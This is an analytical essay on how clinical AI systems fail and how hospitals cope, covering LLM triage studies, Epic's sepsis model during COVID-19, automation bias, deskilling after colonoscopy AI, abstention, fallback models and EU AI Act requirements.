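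They also argued that their clean, complete vignettes probably made the task easier than real use, so performance with real patients was unlikely to be better. That is plausible for a single message, but in a conversation the chatbot can ask for whatever is missing.

Instructions can matter as much as the answer format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also told several models to act as an experienced clinician, to distinguish serious problems from urgent ones, and to choose one of four named kinds of care. Compared with plain free text, accuracy under these instructions rose from 74.2 to 90.0 per cent for GPT-5.3 Instant but fell from 80.8 to 66.7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered each case only once with the new instructions, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even so, a hospital that switched models and kept the same prompt could lose a good deal of accuracy.

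### Spelling, tone and the patient's own words

Patients also differ in how they write. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in ways that should not affect care, such as adding typing errors, extra spaces, or hesitant or dramatic language. The four models they tested, including GPT-4, were roughly 7 to 9 per cent more likely to recommend that patients manage their condition themselves when given the altered messages.

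In 2026, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found much less sensitivity to wording. Rewriting the vignettes as patients' messages and allowing free text lowered accuracy by only 3 points. Keeping the original wording but removing the instructions on how to answer made almost no difference. For the same cases, 81.4 per cent of answers were acceptable with the instructions and 80.6 per cent without them.

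Newer models may be part of the reason, but the two studies also measured different things. Gourabathina and colleagues measured changes in the advice, as a flip rate does, while Fraile Navarro and colleagues compared accuracy, which stays the same if rewording corrects as many errors as it causes. Half of the 60 vignettes also have two acceptable levels, so a model can switch between them without losing accuracy.

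Gourabathina and colleagues deliberately added errors and emotional language, while the later rewrites were fluent and meant to keep all the clinical facts. A physician compared the 60 rewrites with the originals and found that 8 had accidentally changed the urgency or the content, for example by softening a warning sign. The researchers replaced those 8. Without that check, they might have mistaken a reasonable response to different facts for brittleness.

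### People using chatbots for advice

In all these tests, researchers wrote the messages and scored the model's answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised trial to see what happens when ordinary people write the messages. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them to identify the condition and choose the right kind of care. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used any source they liked.

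| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right kind of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

The people who used the models did no better than the control group on either measure. The models alone were good at naming conditions but only moderately good at judging urgency, so knowing what is wrong with a patient is not enough for triage. Most of the models' accuracy in naming conditions was lost in conversation with users. Participants often left out important details, and the models frequently mixed good and bad suggestions, which participants struggled to tell apart.

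Small differences in wording sometimes changed the model's advice a great deal. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. The model told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The participants were acting out scenarios, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or be quicker to call an ambulance. The three models also date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Tests that use complete vignettes can't measure this ability, because no details are missing.

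## When a clinical model fails and staff must take over

The harm a brittle model does depends partly on the people who work with it. A nurse can check one false alert at the bedside in two minutes, but thirty take an hour that other patients need. Staff can also manage without a model more easily if they still practise the task themselves. Hospitals in the United States faced this kind of failure in the spring of 2020, when COVID-19 changed their mix of patients.

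### Sepsis alerts during the pandemic

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages a patient's organs and can be fatal. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, including the University of Michigan's. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that Michigan switched the model off in April 2020 because it was producing false alerts.

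They attribute the problem to distribution shift, because COVID-19 changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. Suppose 40 patients have a fever and 12 of them have bacterial sepsis, so an alert based on fever is right 30 per cent of the time. Then 40 more patients arrive with fever and COVID-19, and only 2 of them have bacterial sepsis. The alert is now right for 14 of 80 patients, or 17.5 per cent, although nobody has changed the model.

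In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts in four health systems, including at most one per patient per day.

| Weeks from first COVID-19 case | −3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 9,830 | 8,593 | 6,861 | 6,634 | 6,536 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 921 | 911 | 1,042 | 1,363 | 1,504 |
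| Patients with an alert | 9% | 9% | 11% | 15% | 21% | 23% |

Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, alerts rose by 43 per cent while the number of patients fell by 35 per cent. Part of the change came from hospitals cancelling elective surgery, which sent home many of the healthier patients. But even if none of the patients who left had been triggering alerts, the earlier 953 alerts a day among the remaining 6,634 patients would come to 14 per cent, not 21. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients or existing patients whose scores had risen.

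Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so the count doesn't show whether those alerts were wrong. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike in sepsis alerts*, Karandeep Singh, who headed the committee overseeing the hospital's clinical AI, gave both sicker patients and distribution shift as reasons for the rise. Even a correct alert could be unhelpful, because many hospitals had designed their sepsis response around bacterial infections.

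Michigan paused the alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had reported getting too many. The failure was easy to notice, and Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail that way. If the shift had made the model miss cases instead, the nurses would have received fewer alerts and had little reason to complain.

Finlayson and colleagues list many less obvious causes of dataset shift. A laboratory may adopt a more sensitive test, a software update may redefine one of the model's inputs, or a city hospital may take over rural clinics. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals make it easy for staff to report odd predictions, tell them what came of their reports, and run a model at a new site before showing anyone its output.

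### How well the sepsis models work in ordinary times

Switching the model off probably did Michigan's patients little harm, because it had not been much use before the pandemic. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* reports that, in a test on almost 40,000 of the hospital's admissions, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and rarely found one that staff had not already flagged. The article links these results to COVID-19, but the admissions date from 2018 and 2019, so the pandemic can't have caused them. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of this first version of the model have produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

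Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can tune to its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four systems. The new version beat the first in all four, but its results varied a good deal between them. For each system, the researchers set the alert threshold to catch 60 per cent of the sepsis cases they analysed.

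| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The last row reflects a limit that Epic set. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour of a visit if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out everyone who developed sepsis in that hour without one. That left 69.9 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan. The model caught 60 per cent of those, or 42 per cent of all sepsis cases. A hospital that is slow to run blood tests gets less from the model, even if the model is accurate for other patients.

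The alerts were live during the test, so they may have prompted doctors to order the antibiotics and cultures that the researchers used to identify sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues avoided this in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) by running the second version on 198,494 visits in the Boston area without alerting doctors. Its AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition of sepsis. Under the definition used to train it, the AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Much of the higher figure therefore came from telling ill patients apart from the many who soon went home, which doctors can often do unaided.

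Dutta and colleagues found no decline over nearly six months in 2024, but those months were ordinary. Neither test shows how the second version would perform in another pandemic.

### Bainbridge's argument

Michigan's nurses and doctors could carry on without the model because they had kept looking for sepsis themselves. Bainbridge wrote about control rooms, where automation does most of the work and a person takes over only when it fails.

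Her argument starts from how designers divide the work. They automate what they can specify and leave the operator the tasks they can't work out how to automate. The operator then has to watch a system that usually works and handle the rare, difficult cases in which it doesn't.

Monitoring a plant gives an operator little practice at controlling it. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After years of monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. People also recall knowledge less easily when they seldom use it, and they learn how a plant behaves mainly by controlling it and seeing the results.

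Someone who takes over suddenly also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. In an emergency, an operator has to act before building that picture.

Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but they are likely to be out of practice and busier. Bainbridge concluded that automation gives people a task that only someone already in control could do. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or practice on a simulator, though she accepted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault.

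The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but they hold more in some jobs than in others. Most clinical models advise a doctor who still does the task, so they take away less practice than an automatic controller does. Bainbridge's paper contains no measurements of how quickly a doctor's skill fades.

### Colonoscopy after the AI is removed

Colonoscopy is a good test case because the AI does only part of the job. The doctor steers a camera through the bowel while software marks possible polyps on the screen. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Researchers judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

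Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found that this rate fell at four Polish centres in examinations without AI, from 28.4 per cent before the centres introduced the software to 22.4 per cent afterwards. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats the result as a signal that needs testing, because a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes. One such change was workload, which rose from 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the software arrived to 1,382, including those with and without AI, in the three months after.

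A Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
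| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors' apparent lasting improvement is an effect of averaging. Three of them, all with below-average rates, did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase. If each doctor had done the same share of the work as in the first phase, the group's final rate would have been about 30 per cent. The researchers also found no significant change when they used a model that allows for differences between doctors. An average over all examinations can therefore move by several percentage points when nobody's skill has changed, which is another reason to be cautious about the Polish figures.

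The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a loss of skill either. The range of plausible results for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial had no control group, and each doctor used the AI for only 69 to 312 examinations. It also would not have detected any decline in how well doctors spotted polyps smaller than 5 millimetres.

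Even if the Polish result is right, it is not a good reason to avoid the software. Sánchez cites a randomised trial in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. Suppose that doctors who are used to AI detect 6 points less without it, or 34.4 per cent. Their overall rate would still be above 40.4 per cent as long as the AI was available more than about 30 per cent of the time. Loss of skill matters far more when a single human error without the machine can be disastrous, as in an aircraft.

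### Doctors who receive wrong advice

A model can also fail while it is still running, and its users then have to notice the failure. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct advice made a right decision ten times as likely, and wrong advice made decisions less accurate than they were without AI. The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, since a probability above 10 per cent can't increase tenfold.

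Training in AI doesn't necessarily protect doctors from a model's errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's advice. Those who received sound advice throughout scored 84.9 per cent on average, while those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3 per cent. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, it must have averaged about 62 per cent on the other three.

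The trial had no group working without AI, so the researchers can't tell how much of the gap comes from good advice helping and how much from bad advice doing harm. An earlier experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), has the same weakness. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

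Doctors also ignore good advice. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74 per cent, although the model alone scored 92 per cent. This seems to be partly because doctors can't tell when the model is right.

There is less evidence from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, which suggests little copying. However, the researchers didn't plant errors in the chatbot's output, so the trial doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught them.

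The harm from a failing model depends on how often its advice is wrong. Suppose a doctor is right 75 per cent of the time alone, 85 per cent with good advice and 60 per cent with bad advice. Using the model improves the doctor's accuracy as long as less than 40 per cent of its advice is bad. If 5 per cent is bad, the doctor is right 83.75 per cent of the time. If a shift in the patient population suddenly raises the share of bad advice to 60 per cent, the doctor is right only 70 per cent of the time and would do better to ignore the model.

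### Passing cases to staff

Abstention prevents some of this harm, because a model can't mislead anyone when it gives no prediction. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues built COMPOSER, a sepsis model that can abstain (*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, 2021). It uses conformal prediction, which measures how unusual a new record is compared with a stored set. With a cut-off of 5 per cent, for example, the model gives no prediction if only 12 of 1,000 stored records (1.2 per cent) are at least as unusual as the new patient's.

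When a model abstains, staff must handle the case. In a hypothetical emergency department with 1,000 patients, the model is wrong about 5 per cent of familiar cases and 40 per cent of unfamiliar ones. It abstains on three-quarters of the unfamiliar cases and, by mistake, on 5 per cent of the familiar ones. Nurses are wrong about 10 per cent of the cases they receive and spend three minutes on each. The second column shows the results when an outbreak triples the number of unfamiliar cases.

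| | Ordinary period | Outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar / unfamiliar cases | 800 / 200 | 400 / 600 |
| Errors if the model decides every case | 120 | 260 |
| Cases passed to nurses | 190 | 470 |
| Errors by the model on the rest | 58 | 79 |
| Errors by nurses | 19 | 47 |
| Errors avoided | 43 | 134 |
| Extra nursing time | 9.5 hours | 23.5 hours |

In the ordinary period, abstention avoids 43 errors and adds 190 cases to the nurses' work, or about 4.4 cases for each error avoided. During the outbreak it avoids 134 errors, about three times as many, but only if the department can find 23.5 hours of nursing time. If the nurses have to rush and get 30 per cent of their cases wrong, it avoids only 40. Abstention therefore makes a model's failure more gradual only if enough staff are free when the model fails.

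### Simpler models for when data are missing

A fallback model can take some of that load. *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* (Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that the payments company Trustly uses to detect fraud. The main model relies on data from many banks. If one group of data is missing, the system switches to a model trained without it. If the main model is slow to respond, the system may try again. If none of these models can be reached, a very small model inside the main application makes the decision.

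Trustly can measure each fallback's accuracy in advance, which is the advantage of using fallbacks over a single robust model. On a standard score for detecting rare events, the worst ordinary fallback was about 9 per cent below the main model, and the emergency model was 58 per cent below it. Trustly used the emergency model for fewer than one payment in ten million. These are the company's own figures, and they come from fraud detection rather than medicine.

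Covering every combination of missing data takes many fallback models. Polleti and colleagues give the maximum as the factorial of the number of data groups, N. The correct figure is 2^N − 2, because each group is either present or absent, and two cases (all present and all absent) need no fallback. Both formulas give 6 for three groups, but for five groups the factorial gives 120 and the correct number is 30. Polleti and colleagues sensibly suggest keeping only the fallbacks that add useful accuracy.

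A hospital could similarly switch to a simpler score in the first hour of a visit, when the second version of Epic's sepsis model can't give a reliable score without a blood count. One candidate is quick SOFA, a bedside score that gives one point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. It is less accurate than Epic's model but needs no laboratory tests. The switch only works if the software detects missing or incorrect data, and it might not detect a glucose reading in the wrong unit.

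### Reducing the load when the machine stops

A fallback or an abstention does not help if it leaves people with more work than they can handle. Edwards and Lee's air traffic paper, *Towards Designing Graceful Degradation into Trajectory Based Operations*, cites a definition under which a degraded system must stay safe until demand has fallen to a level it can handle. A degraded mode therefore needs an explicit limit, such as the number of aircraft that may enter a sector without automation, and a way to enforce it.

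They also raise a problem that makes Bainbridge's worse. Automation allows controllers to handle more aircraft with smaller safety margins. If it fails, a controller may face more aircraft than anyone could manage by hand. Hospitals could create the same problem. In a Swedish mammography trial that Sánchez reviews, AI reduced the work of reading scans by 44 per cent. A hospital that cut its radiologists' hours to match would leave them with about 79 per cent more work than those hours were set for whenever the AI was unavailable, even if their skills were intact.

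Stopping isn't always safe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a robot can cause harm by stopping while it is balancing or carrying a load, and should instead move to whichever state has the least risk.

Several small problems can also combine. *Designing Graceful Degradation into Complex Systems* (Edwards and Lee, 2018), a study for NASA, draws on interviews with 12 retired air traffic controllers about failures they had experienced. The interviews suggest that technical, environmental and human causes compound one another. Suppose a controller can manage 20 aircraft with a planning tool and 14 without it, and normally has 12. A storm that raises the number to 16 is manageable, and so is a failure of the tool on a calm day. If both happen, the controller has two aircraft too many. Testing each cause separately would not have revealed this problem. The interviews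 rely on memory and don't measure the size of these effects, but they are a good reason to test combinations of causes.

### Graceful extensibility

Fallbacks and degraded modes deal with failures that someone has foreseen. Woods's *The theory of graceful extensibility* (2018) examines how systems stretch their capacity to meet surprises. Surfing Complexity's *There is no escape from the adaptive universe* (2020) sets out the theory's two assumptions, that resources are always finite and that change never stops. Together they imply that every system will eventually meet a situation it can't handle as designed.

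The theory counts people as part of the system. Surfing Complexity gives the example of engineers who redirect traffic or change settings when they meet a fault that no manual covers. Although the software alone has failed, the system of software and engineers has adapted. Michigan's response to the sepsis alerts fits this description, because nurses could report the problem, a committee had the authority to act, and clinicians could still recognise sepsis.

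Such capacity has to exist before the surprise, when it can look like waste. A spare nurse on a quiet night adds nothing to the department's average performance. Graceful extensibility is also hard to test. If researchers infer it only from the fact that a hospital coped, it doesn't explain why the hospital coped. Navon made a similar complaint about "resources" in theories of attention. The concept is more useful when a hospital measures something in advance, such as how quickly it can bring in extra staff or turn off a model.

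### What European law will require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise in the system or in its surroundings. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. Redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, is one option, so a backup plan is not always compulsory. The article sets no minimum level of performance after a fault.

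These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including emergency patient triage. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Another article of the Act requires hospitals to assign competent, trained people to oversee a high-risk system, but the Act doesn't specify how many of them must be free to take over when the system fails.
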